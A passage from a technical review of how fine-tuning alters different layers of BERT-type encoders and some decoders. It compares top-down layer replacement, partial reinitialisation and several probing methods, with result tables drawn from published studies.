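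In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) had already reset the top layers of BERT-large and its pooler, a small module between the CLS state and the classifier. They compared the results after three epochs and after longer training.

| Task | 3 epochs, pre-trained top | 3 epochs, reset top | Longer, pre-trained top | Longer, reset top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 69.5 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.1 |
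| CoLA | 63.0 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 61.9 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |

On the small MNLI sample, resetting the top layers raised the score by 14.2 points after three epochs but by only 1.3 after longer training. The pre-trained top layers mainly seem to slow learning down. With enough updates, fine-tuning can adapt them almost as well as it can train new ones.

Resetting a single layer makes much less difference. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reset each of BERT's 12 layers in turn and fine-tuned on three GLUE tasks. It found little effect, except from resetting the first layer for CoLA. The paper suggests that either the layers contain overlapping information or a new layer learns easily because its neighbours constrain what it has to do. If the last layer alone were badly suited to new tasks, replacing it should have helped noticeably,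 so the problem may lie in several top layers together.

BERT's slope is 0.265 even when training continues with masked-word prediction. This is harder to explain by specialisation, because the objective has not changed and the top layers have no new task to adapt to. Specialisation may still explain why some objectives produce steeper profiles than others. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* compares the gradients that each objective produces at the last hidden state with those of the original objective. In eight of nine models, the objectives that differed more from pre-training tended to have steeper slopes, but with only four or five objectives per model, the evidence is only suggestive.

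### The old head and the new last layer

Fine-tuning does not require the last layer to stay compatible with the MLM head. The new classifier trains alongside the encoder and can adapt to whatever layer 12 produces. Layer 6 is more constrained, because the six layers above it would have to adapt to any large change in its output. The last layer's output can therefore change so much that the MLM head predicts poorly from it, without hurting performance on the new task.

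A two-number hidden state shows how much this can matter. Suppose the head scores "cat" by the first number and "dog" by the second. For the state (3, 1), the scores are 3 and 1, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.88. If fine-tuning rotates every state by 90 degrees, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3), and the probability of "cat" falls to 0.018. When "cat" is the correct word, perplexity rises from 1.1 to about 56, even though the state contains the same information. Rotating the head in the same way would bring the probability back to 0.88.

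If the rotation happened in layer 12, restoring that layer would remove all the damage. The replacement curve would show that layer 12 caused the rise in perplexity, but not that the layer had lost information about words. Training a new MLM head on the frozen fine-tuned encoder would test whether that information had survived.

*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* raises a similar concern about its own measurements on decoders. Passing hidden states through the output head shows how easily the answer can be recovered from a layer, not how much the layer's states have changed. Direct comparisons of the states avoid this problem. They also show the largest changes near the output, both in those decoders and, with RSA, in BERT, so the head cannot have created the whole pattern.

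The BERT-large replacement curves are also hard to explain by the head alone. If the only problem had been the head's poor fit with the last layer, restoring that layer would have fixed it, but recovery often took about ten restored layers. The remaining damage must come from further down, possibly from a similar mismatch between the restored layers and the fine-tuned ones below them.

### Parsing and pre-norm encoders

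Fine-tuning on dependency parsing changed BERT from about layer 4 or 5 upwards, reaching much lower layers than fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD. Merchant and colleagues point to such differences between tasks as a reason to consider explanations other than vanishing gradients. If vanishing gradients were the only cause, the same network with the same kind of optimiser should show a similar pattern of change across layers for every task. Training length complicates the comparison, because the parser trained for 20 epochs, while the other two models followed BERT's original recipe, which normally takes about three. The parser's lower layers therefore had more time to change.

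The classifier's position does not explain the exception either, because the parser and the SQuAD model both use the hidden states of all the words, yet only the parser changed so deeply. The specialisation argument explains the exception better if it is extended to say that fine-tuning changes the network from the point where its existing processing stops being useful. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a parse tree may take several layers. But they offered this explanation after seeing the result, and they had reason to expect the opposite, since earlier studies had found that pre-trained BERT already contains much of the information a parser needs.

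Pre-norm encoders would test the normalisation argument better. If it is right, their profile should be flatter. The evidence so far is mixed. Vision transformers, which are pre-norm, had few critical layers after fine-tuning on medical images, but that experiment measured performance on the new task rather than damage to the old one. GPT-2, a pre-norm decoder, has a steep slope of 0.513 for next-token prediction, and equalising its updates raises it to 0.605.

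No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test these explanations by fine-tuning a pre-norm text encoder such as ModernBERT. The closest is Touchent and de la Clergerie's work on continued pre-training, in which the upper layers of ModernBERT-style encoders moved far from their starting point, but it had no post-norm version for comparison. In 2020, Xiong and colleagues pre-trained pre-norm and post-norm versions of BERT on the same kind of text and fine-tuned both on RTE and a paraphrase task. They reported how quickly the two versions learned, but not which layers changed.

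## What probing finds across layers before and after fine-tuning

A probe is a new classifier trained on the hidden states after fine-tuning, so unlike the old MLM head, it can often still detect information that fine-tuning has encoded differently. Each probe tests for one property, such as a word's part of speech or whether two words have been swapped.

### The procedure

Probing an encoder layer by layer takes four steps:

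1. Freeze the encoder, so that training the probe cannot alter it.
2. Run labelled text through it and store the hidden states of every layer.
3. For each layer, train a separate small classifier to predict the label from that layer's states.
4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on new text and compare the layers.

The simplest classifier is a linear probe,

p(label) = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the hidden state, A and b are the only trained weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. To study fine-tuning, one repeats all four steps on the fine-tuned encoder and subtracts the accuracies. A property of a whole sentence needs a single vector as input, which can come from CLS-pooling or mean-pooling.

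High probing accuracy at layer 8 shows that the information is available there, but an earlier layer may have computed it, since residual connections carry earlier results upwards.

### The layer profile of pre-trained BERT

The best-known summary of BERT's layers comes from Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* They probed the CLS state at each of BERT-base's 12 layers on ten sentence-level tasks and concluded that surface features are at the bottom, syntax is in the middle and semantics is at the top. These are seven of the ten tasks, with accuracy in percent:

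| Property to detect | Type | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Singular or plural subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
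| Two joined clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |
| A noun or verb replaced by another | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |

The summary fits these numbers only loosely. Swapped words, a syntactic property, peak at layer 9, while subject number, which the task collection counts as semantic, peaks at layer 6. Most of the curves are fairly flat near their peaks, so the exact best layer means little.

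Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, studied words and phrases instead of whole sentences, mainly in the 24-layer BERT-large. They used edge probing, in which the classifier receives only the hidden states of the words in question and has to label them or the relation between them. Their classifier could draw on every layer at once through a weighted sum,

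h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₂₄h₂₄)

where h₀ to h₂₄ are a token's states at each depth, the weights s₀ to s₂₄ are learned and add up to one, and γ is an overall scale. The average layer number under these weights gives a task's centre of gravity. As a second measure, they trained a series of probes with access to layers 0 to l and recorded how much the score rose with each added layer.

Both measures put the tasks in roughly the order in which a traditional language-processing system performs them: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom), then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, and semantic information was spread over most of the network.

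However, the measures pointed to different depths. For many tasks, the scores rose most within layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that shallow statistics are enough to guess many easy cases in the early layers, while hard cases need the later ones. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", for example, the probes first labelled Toronto as a city and switched to a sports team only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked".

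A method that trains no classifier on labels supports the order. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each layer's hidden states on ordinary text and measured how improbable the states of a faulty sentence were. Grammatical errors made the states improbable at lower layers than semantic errors did. Within syntax, *Derivational Probing* (2025) reports that BERT builds small units such as subject noun phrases in its lower layers and combines them into the structure of the whole sentence in higher layers.

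*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers. Of these, 56 reported which layers probes for syntax worked best in, most often the middle ones. The papers typically describe syntax as stronger in the middle layers, not absent from the others, and they differ on where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin.

### When the probe learns the task itself

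A powerful enough classifier can score well on hidden states that do little more than identify the word. It could memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, say, with no help from anything the encoder worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on these meaningless labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

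selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The test used ELMo, an encoder from before BERT that is built from recurrent networks. A linear probe on its first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was barely better at the real task but far better at memorising. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real-tag accuracy by only a tenth of a point. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

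Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to decode there.

The check assumes that hidden states can't help a probe predict random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its probing method reached 74.48% on randomly assigned tags and would have counted as the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite. Hidden states encode which word they represent, and a fixed random tag depends only on the word, so a high control score may partly reflect the encoder.

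Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The better the states predict the labels, the fewer bits the sender has to transmit. In the online version of the method, the sender transmits the first small block of t₁ labels without any prediction. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to encode the next block, retrain, and continue. With K possible labels, the total length in bits is

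L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels, given the probe trained so far)

A property that a probe can learn from a few examples gives a short code. To compare tasks, one divides the code length without prediction, N log₂ K bits for N labels of K kinds, by the probe's code length L. This ratio is called the compression. For 10,000 labels of four kinds, the code without prediction takes 20,000 bits, so a code of 4,000 bits gives a compression of 5.

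Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Accuracy on random tags is within eight points of accuracy on real ones, but the code for random tags is five to six times longer, so memorising shows up in code length even with a large probe. Layer 2 is more selective than layer 1 (7.9 against 5.6), but layer 1 does better on code length. Code length seems the sounder measure for comparing layers, because a layer can become more selective just by making word identity harder to read, without representing parts of speech any better.

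Linear probes have the opposite weakness and can miss information that a hidden state contains. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and a sentence is grammatical when they have the same sign. A small neural network would classify the sentences perfectly, but a linear probe would do badly because no straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

### The same information at other depths

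*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compares BERT-base with two related 12-layer models, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet is trained to predict the words of a text in shuffled order, and ELECTRA is trained to spot words that a smaller network has replaced.

They first showed that the weighted sum can mislead. In XLNet, the vectors leaving the embedding table are much shorter than those of later layers. A vector a tenth as long needs ten times the weight to contribute equally, so a large weight on the embeddings need not mean that they hold much information. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore measured compression at each layer separately. These are the layers where it was highest:

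| Property | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |

Fayyaz and colleagues use centre of gravity to conclude that linguistic information sits lower in XLNet than in BERT and higher in ELECTRA. The peaks support this for XLNet on three of these four properties. ELECTRA's peaks are mostly no later than BERT's, and its peak for named entities comes three layers earlier. The models differ more clearly in how well they retain information above the peak. At layer 11, compression for dependencies is 15.4 in ELECTRA, 12.1 in BERT and 10.4 in XLNet.

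They suspect pre-training causes this, much as in the specialisation argument. BERT and XLNet end by predicting particular words, while ELECTRA needs context all the way to its output.

Training details may also affect which layers probe well. *MoLEx* (2025) probed every layer of RoBERTa and found the last one strong on almost every task, unlike BERT's, even though the two models have nearly the same design and objective. Recent probing of encoders still concentrates on BERT and its variants, which supply 58% of all the results that Graichen and colleagues collected. *'Layer su Layer'* (2026), for instance, trains a logistic-regression probe on every layer of four BERT-type models to study an Italian construction. Probing results for pre-trained BERT are therefore weak evidence about a newer encoder such as ModernBERT.

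### Sentence-level probes after fine-tuning

Mosbach and colleagues probed every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT before and after fine-tuning, using linear classifiers and both kinds of pooling. Their three tasks, which Jawahar and colleagues had also used, were detecting two swapped neighbouring words (bigram-shift), two swapped clauses (coordination inversion), and a replaced noun or verb (odd-man-out). Memorising vocabulary helps little with the first two, because a swap leaves the same words in the sentence.

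Accuracy on bigram-shift changed most clearly. The table gives the average change in percentage points for the lower and upper layers (layer 0 is the output of the embedding table).

| Model and fine-tuning task | CLS-pooling, layers 0–6 | CLS-pooling, layers 7–12 | Mean-pooling, layers 0–6 | Mean-pooling, layers 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | +0.07 | +4.73 | +0.23 | +1.45 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −1.02 | −4.63 | −0.37 | −3.24 |
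| RoBERTa, CoLA | +0.58 | +5.35 | +0.69 | +1.74 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | −2.41 | −7.22 | −0.23 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT, CoLA | +1.55 | +3.39 | +0.26 | +0.66 |
| ALBERT, SST-2 | −1.94 | −5.15 | −0.70 | −2.73 |

In every row, the upper layers changed more than the lower ones. Fine-tuning on acceptability judgments made word order easier for the probe to detect, while fine-tuning on sentiment made it harder. These figures are averages over six layers, so they can hide large differences between layers. BERT's −4.63 could mean a loss of about that size in every layer, or a loss of 2 points in five layers and nearly 18 in the last.

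BERT's gain from fine-tuning on CoLA probably reflects existing information being gathered into the first token more than new grammatical knowledge. The gain shrinks from 4.73 points with CLS-pooling to 1.45 with mean-pooling. Even after fine-tuning, the first token's state was not significantly better than the average over all tokens had been in the pre-trained model, so most of the information was already spread across the sentence. The wider attention under CLS-pooling also suggests this explanation. RoBERTa fine-tuned on the entailment task RTE shows the same pattern on coordination inversion, gaining 3.27 points under CLS-pooling and losing 0.48 under mean-pooling.

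The choice of pooling cannot explain the losses after fine-tuning on SST-2, because some are larger with mean-pooling. On coordination inversion, RoBERTa's upper layers lose 0.63 points with the first token and 3.83 with mean-pooling. A likely reason is that pre-training never required RoBERTa's first token to represent the sentence, so its score on this task was already low before fine-tuning and had less room to fall.

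The same caution applies when comparing probing tasks. In BERT's upper layers, fine-tuning on SST-2 lowered probing accuracy by 4.63 points on bigram-shift (detecting swapped words) and 1.28 on odd-man-out (detecting replaced words). But Jawahar and colleagues' probes of uncased BERT averaged about 86% on the first task and 63% on the second in these layers, and guessing gives 50% on both. As shares of the accuracy above chance, the two losses are much closer, at roughly 13% and 10%.

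### Word-level probes after fine-tuning

Merchant and colleagues used edge probing on BERT-base before and after fine-tuning on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. Scores fell after fine-tuning in 21 of the 24 combinations of fine-tuning task and probing task, usually by a small amount. The table gives six of the eight probing tasks, scored by F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The "no context" column shows how much worse the probe does with only BERT's embedding table.

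| Probing task | Pre-trained BERT | No context | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.53 | −8.99 | −0.17 | −1.52 | −0.22 |
| Phrases (constituents) | 84.35 | −24.13 | −2.18 | +0.08 | +4.35 |
| Dependencies | 95.45 | −15.57 | −0.51 | −2.49 | +0.18 |
| Semantic roles | 92.87 | −13.57 | −0.36 | −2.90 | −0.50 |
| Coreference | 95.72 | −5.82 | −0.49 | −0.84 | −1.22 |
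| Relations between entities | 79.50 | −20.68 | −0.75 | −0.37 | −2.53 |

Scores varied by about 0.7 between fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint, by 0.5 between probing runs, and by 1.0 between pre-training runs. Merchant and colleagues judge the changes comparable to this variation and conclude that there was no catastrophic forgetting.

The conclusion is fair, but comparing the changes with noise understates some of them, since six of the 24 are more than twice 0.7. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the probe for semantic roles lost 2.90 points, about a fifth of the 13.57 points that context had added, so most of that information was still readable.

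Their second method, the structural probe, tests whether the geometry of the hidden states matches the grammatical tree. It learns a matrix B so that

‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

approximates the number of steps between words i and j in the tree. Unlike the edge-probe scores, these results come layer by layer. Fine-tuning on parsing improved them from layer 5 upwards, close to where RSA found that the parser's hidden states began to diverge. MNLI and SQuAD caused small drops, chiefly in the final layer. The drops were larger when the probe had to produce an exact tree than when its distances only had to rank word pairs in the right order, so the broad arrangement of the words held up better than the details.

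### Marked losses in one study and little forgetting in the other

Fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD had fairly similar effects on probing results in two studies, although Mosbach and colleagues describe substantial changes and Merchant and colleagues describe a conservative process that largely preserves linguistic features. In BERT's upper layers, Mosbach's sentence-level probes lost between 1.5 and 1.9 points of accuracy on bigram-shift and odd-man-out, and gained slightly on coordination inversion. Merchant's word-level probes lost between 1.5 and 2.9 points of F1 on parts of speech, dependencies and semantic roles. Accuracy and F1 are different scales, but there is no sign here that one team saw heavy forgetting where the other saw none.

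The largest losses came with SST-2 and RoBERTa, which only Mosbach and colleagues tested. Sentiment classification may depend less on word order than question answering does on grammar. RoBERTa also lost more than BERT after fine-tuning on SQuAD, dropping 4.33 points on bigram-shift under CLS-pooling, compared with 1.50 for BERT.

The probes also differ in what they can recover. An edge probe is a small neural network, so it can detect information that a linear classifier misses. It reads the states of the relevant words directly, whereas a sentence-level probe has to detect one swapped pair from a single vector for the whole sentence. Edge probing also normally combines all the layers, so if layer 12 loses a property that layer 7 still encodes, the probe can use layer 7 and its score will hardly drop. A separate probe on layer 12 would show the full loss.

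Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, as Merchant and colleagues had, and measured compression for dependencies at every layer. It fell by 6% at layer 1, 7% at layer 6, 13% at layer 9 and 12% at layer 12. Merchant and colleagues' edge probe had lost only 0.51 points, or about half a percent of its score. Fayyaz and colleagues used mean-pooling and five epochs, so the match isn't exact, but the results show that a property can become harder to extract with little effect on the accuracy a strong probe finally reaches. BERT's losses occurred in early layers as well as late ones, while XLNet's were concentrated at the top. At layer 12, compression for dependencies fell from 7.26 to 3.08 in XLNet and from 13.62 to 11.98 in ELECTRA.

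Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning on SST-2 removed information about word order or only made it unreadable to a linear classifier. Training a small non-linear probe on the same hidden states and comparing code lengths would help answer this. Experiments on small decoders suggest that fine-tuning removes information slowly. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained such models on text from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text made without some of its rules. The old behaviour disappeared quickly, but the internal representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. If encoders are similar, one epoch of SST-2 is more likely to have made information about word order harder to read than to have erased it.

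## Where layer replacement and probing agree and where they differ

Layer replacement and probing hold different parts of an experiment fixed, so their results support different conclusions.

| | Top-down layer replacement | Probing |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The text and the MLM head | The weights of the encoder |
| Varies | Which layers have their pre-trained weights | Which layer supplies the hidden states |
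| Result | Perplexity of each hybrid model | Accuracy for one property at each layer |
| Can show | Which layers' weights account for the loss of an old behaviour | Whether a given type of classifier can detect the property |
| Cannot show | What linguistic information changed | Whether the model uses the property, or which layer's weights changed it |

A layer number also means something different in each method. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 9 discard information about word order and leaves layers 10 to 12 as they were. A probe for word order would score lower at layers 9 to 12, because the later layers cannot get the information back. In top-down replacement, restoring layers 12, 11 and 10 would change nothing, and perplexity would recover only when layer 9 was restored.

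### The same depth with opposite signs

For BERT and RoBERTa, both methods show larger effects in the upper layers. Restoring the last layers removed the rise in perplexity, and Mosbach and colleagues also found that probe accuracy changed more in layers 7 to 12 than in lower layers. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern using probes that classify word meaning, such as whether "Apple" refers to an organisation or a food. Fine-tuning had little effect on BERT's lower layers. It changed the higher layers strongly when the task was part-of-speech tagging and less when it was paraphrase classification.

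Probing showed a difference between CoLA and SST-2 that layer replacement did not. In the upper layers, fine-tuning on CoLA made swapped words easier for a probe to detect, while fine-tuning on SST-2 made them harder to detect.

A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let δ be the distance that fine-tuning moves the hidden states along a direction related to word order, with δ = 0 for the pre-trained model. Pre-training has already brought the masked-word loss close to a minimum, so a move in either direction makes it worse. Probe accuracy has no such minimum at δ = 0 and can go up or down. With invented values,

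log-perplexity = 2.3 + 0.1 δ²

probe accuracy = 85 + 2δ (in percent)

If fine-tuning on CoLA moves the states by +2 and fine-tuning on SST-2 moves them by −2, the probe scores 89% after CoLA and 81% after SST-2. Log-perplexity is 2.7 in both cases, or a perplexity of about 15 instead of 10. If the movement happened in the top layers, the replacement curves would be identical. They would show the depth of the change but not its linguistic content or sign.

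Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that perplexity cannot tell a better encoding of linguistic knowledge from a worse one.

They measured perplexity for a narrower purpose. A probe on the first token may improve merely because that token now attends to more of the sentence, and they expected this to harm masked-word prediction less than a broad change in the hidden states would. This is plausible because the MLM head uses only the state at the masked position. A change in the first token's last hidden state therefore cannot affect perplexity, and a change in its lower states matters only if other tokens attend to them. The smaller rise in perplexity after fine-tuning on CoLA fits this account, although CoLA also involved fewer updates.

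### Four combinations of results

Restoring a group of layers to their pre-trained weights may or may not lower perplexity, and fine-tuning may or may not have changed those layers' probe accuracy. Mosbach and colleagues' results for BERT and RoBERTa include an approximate example of each of the four combinations. The examples are approximate because the replacement results don't include exact values for each layer, so "no" in the first column means no large effect.

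| Replacement effect | Probe change | What it suggests | Example, with average change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fine-tuning affected both masked-word prediction and access to the property | RoBERTa after SST-2, layers 7–12, swapped words, first token: −7.22 points |
| Yes | No | The harmful change concerns something else, or a new probe can adapt to it | RoBERTa after CoLA, layers 7–12, swapped clauses, mean-pooling: +0.02 |
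| No | Yes | The property became easier or harder to detect in a way that hardly affects masked-word prediction | RoBERTa after SST-2, layers 0–6, swapped words, first token: −2.41 |
| No | No | Neither test found a change | BERT after CoLA, layers 0–6, swapped words, first token: +0.07 |

When both methods find an effect, fine-tuning may have made two separate changes in the same layers, so the loss of word-order information may not be why the model predicts words less well. To test whether it is, one has to remove that information and check whether word prediction gets worse.

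In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the hidden states of pre-trained BERT-base. They used a projection to remove the directions the classifier had used, then repeated both steps until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

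Removing part-of-speech information from the last hidden states lowered accuracy on masked words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. A probe could detect where phrases begin with 85.5% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing this information lowered masked-word accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.9%. When the words were visible, removing it raised accuracy slightly. Across the six properties in the visible-word test, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with importance for word prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that a probe can detect information that word prediction hardly depends on.

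This is one possible explanation when probe accuracy changes but layer replacement has no effect. In the RoBERTa example, a simpler explanation is that the MLM head could still use the states of the other tokens. With mean-pooling, the lower layers lost only 0.23 points instead of 2.41, so most of the information was still present elsewhere in the sentence.

When replacing layers has an effect but probing shows no change, the result is harder to interpret. If fine-tuning rotates the hidden states, the old head fails, but a new probe learns the rotated directions and scores as well as before. The probe may also test the wrong property. For example, fine-tuning could have damaged knowledge of rare names but not of clause order. Finally, gains and losses in different layers may cancel out in RoBERTa's average of +0.02.

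Stable probe accuracy does not show that the new task requires the property, either. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained entailment models on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still detected tense with 82.8% accuracy in one of these models, compared with 82.9% in a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from the models' pre-trained word vectors. In a related test on the full dataset, starting from random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. These models were recurrent networks, but fine-tuned transformer encoders also start from weights that already contain much information.

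### Resetting layers before fine-tuning

*Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* compares probing with a different kind of layer replacement, called partial reinitialisation. The researchers gave some of BERT-base's layers random weights, fine-tuned the whole network, and measured its accuracy on the new task. The tasks were SST-2, CoLA and QNLI (deciding whether a passage answers a question).

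The first experiment kept the embeddings and the bottom k layers and reset everything above them, for every k from 0 to 12. It used 500, 5,000 or 50,000 training examples (CoLA is too small for the largest set). Because small samples give erratic results, it included 50 trials with 500 examples and three with the larger sets.

They then probed every layer of the original BERT for the same three tasks, using a linear classifier on the average of the hidden states. Accuracy was close to chance in the first six layers on all three. But when they kept these layers, reset the rest and fine-tuned on plenty of data, the network did far better than one with every layer reset. The early layers' weights were a good starting point for learning the tasks, even though a linear probe could not detect the answers in those layers before fine-tuning.

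With only 500 examples, the curves looked much more like the probing results. The researchers suggest that probing is the extreme case, in which the encoder gets no training. A small dataset allows few useful updates, so the network must rely on what its layers already compute. With more data, it can learn substitutes for the middle and upper layers.

In a second experiment, they used 5,000 examples and blocks of three neighbouring layers. They reset one block to test whether its pre-trained weights were necessary, or kept one block and reset the other nine layers to test whether the kept block's weights were sufficient.

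- On QNLI, almost all of the benefit came from the first four layers.
- On SST-2, resetting the middle layers did the most harm.
- On CoLA, the benefit was spread more evenly over the network.

The layers with the highest probe accuracy were in general neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy after fine-tuning. This result applies to the weights at the start of fine-tuning and does not mean that a fine-tuned model can do without those layers, because fine-tuning could retrain them.

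Much of the benefit of pre-training also comes from how the layers work together. When the researchers shuffled BERT's 12 layers before fine-tuning, average performance fell nearly to the level of a randomly initialised network.

Top-down replacement is done after fine-tuning, with no further training of the hybrid models. It measures where the fine-tuned network differs from the original in ways that affect a chosen behaviour. Partial reinitialisation resets layers before fine-tuning and measures how much their pre-trained weights help the network learn. A top layer can therefore account for most of the damage to masked-word prediction even if resetting it before fine-tuning would not reduce performance on the new task. Replacing layer 12 with random weights after fine-tuning would be a third test, and would probably ruin the model because the other layers could not adapt.

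### A change that early layers carry

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) combined probes with layer exchange in decoder language models to study post-training, the stages that turn a pre-trained language model into an assistant. It covers six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI, and whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true.

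Laubrock measured both the probes and the models' answers by

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, which is chance, and an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1. Negative values mean that the scores tend to rank the texts the wrong way round.

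On textbook summaries, the probes reached a median d′ of 3.70, while many of the models' answers were close to chance. Post-training lowered the answers' average d′ across three collections of texts in all six model families, by a mean of 0.34. On negated statements, it raised d′ in several models. The base version of Apertus, a 32-layer model, ranked false statements above true ones, although a probe could separate them perfectly. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, corrected the answers.

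To locate these changes, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other. These are the results for Apertus:

| Layers 1–8 | Layers 9–32 | d′, authorship of textbook summaries | d′, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 | 1.21 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | 4.15 |

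For authorship, the first eight layers determine the outcome. When these come from the base model, the combined model does at least as well as the full base model, even though the 24 layers above are fine-tuned. For negated statements, most of the improvement comes from layers 9 to 16. It still occurs when the first eight layers come from the base model, but disappears when the first 16 do.

The third row is the hybrid that top-down replacement would produce after 24 steps. Three quarters of its layers have their pre-trained weights back, but the authorship judgments have not recovered at all. This is the reverse of the pattern for masked words in BERT and RoBERTa.

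Probes alone would have suggested a location near the top of Apertus, where the change was most visible, but early weights were enough to produce the change in the answers. Laubrock trained probes on one version of a model and tested them on the other. At the positions of the text itself, the probes lost at most 0.15 in d′ on average at any depth. At the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew with depth and averaged between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network, depending on the collection.

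The negated statements are a clearer case of a replacement effect without a probe change, since newly trained probes scored at the maximum both before and after fine-tuning. But a probe already at its maximum cannot show an improvement. When Laubrock instead trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to negated ones, its d′ rose from −1.43 in the base version of Apertus to +3.05 after fine-tuning.

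On authorship, the hybrid with eight fine-tuned layers at the bottom did worse than both of the models it combines, and 6 of the 18 Apertus hybrids fell reliably outside the range between their two source models. On a control task about general facts, the Apertus hybrids stayed within or close to that range. But the models did well on that task, while their authorship judgments were near chance, where a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. On short chat messages, base layers at the bottom again removed the effect of fine-tuning, but the first eight fine-tuned layers were not enough to produce it. The evidence that the change is in the early layers is therefore good for one collection of texts and mixed for another, and it comes from only two models, Apertus and OLMo 2.

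A training experiment showed more directly that answers can change while probe results stay almost the same. Laubrock fine-tuned the base version of OLMo 2 on 20,000 conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. The labelled examples raised the d′ of the answers from −0.06 to 2.18 on newspaper texts but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on chat messages, where the signs of AI writing were different. The probes' d′ stayed near 3 on newspaper texts and between 1.3 and 1.5 on chat messages.

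### Can probes predict fine-tuning results?

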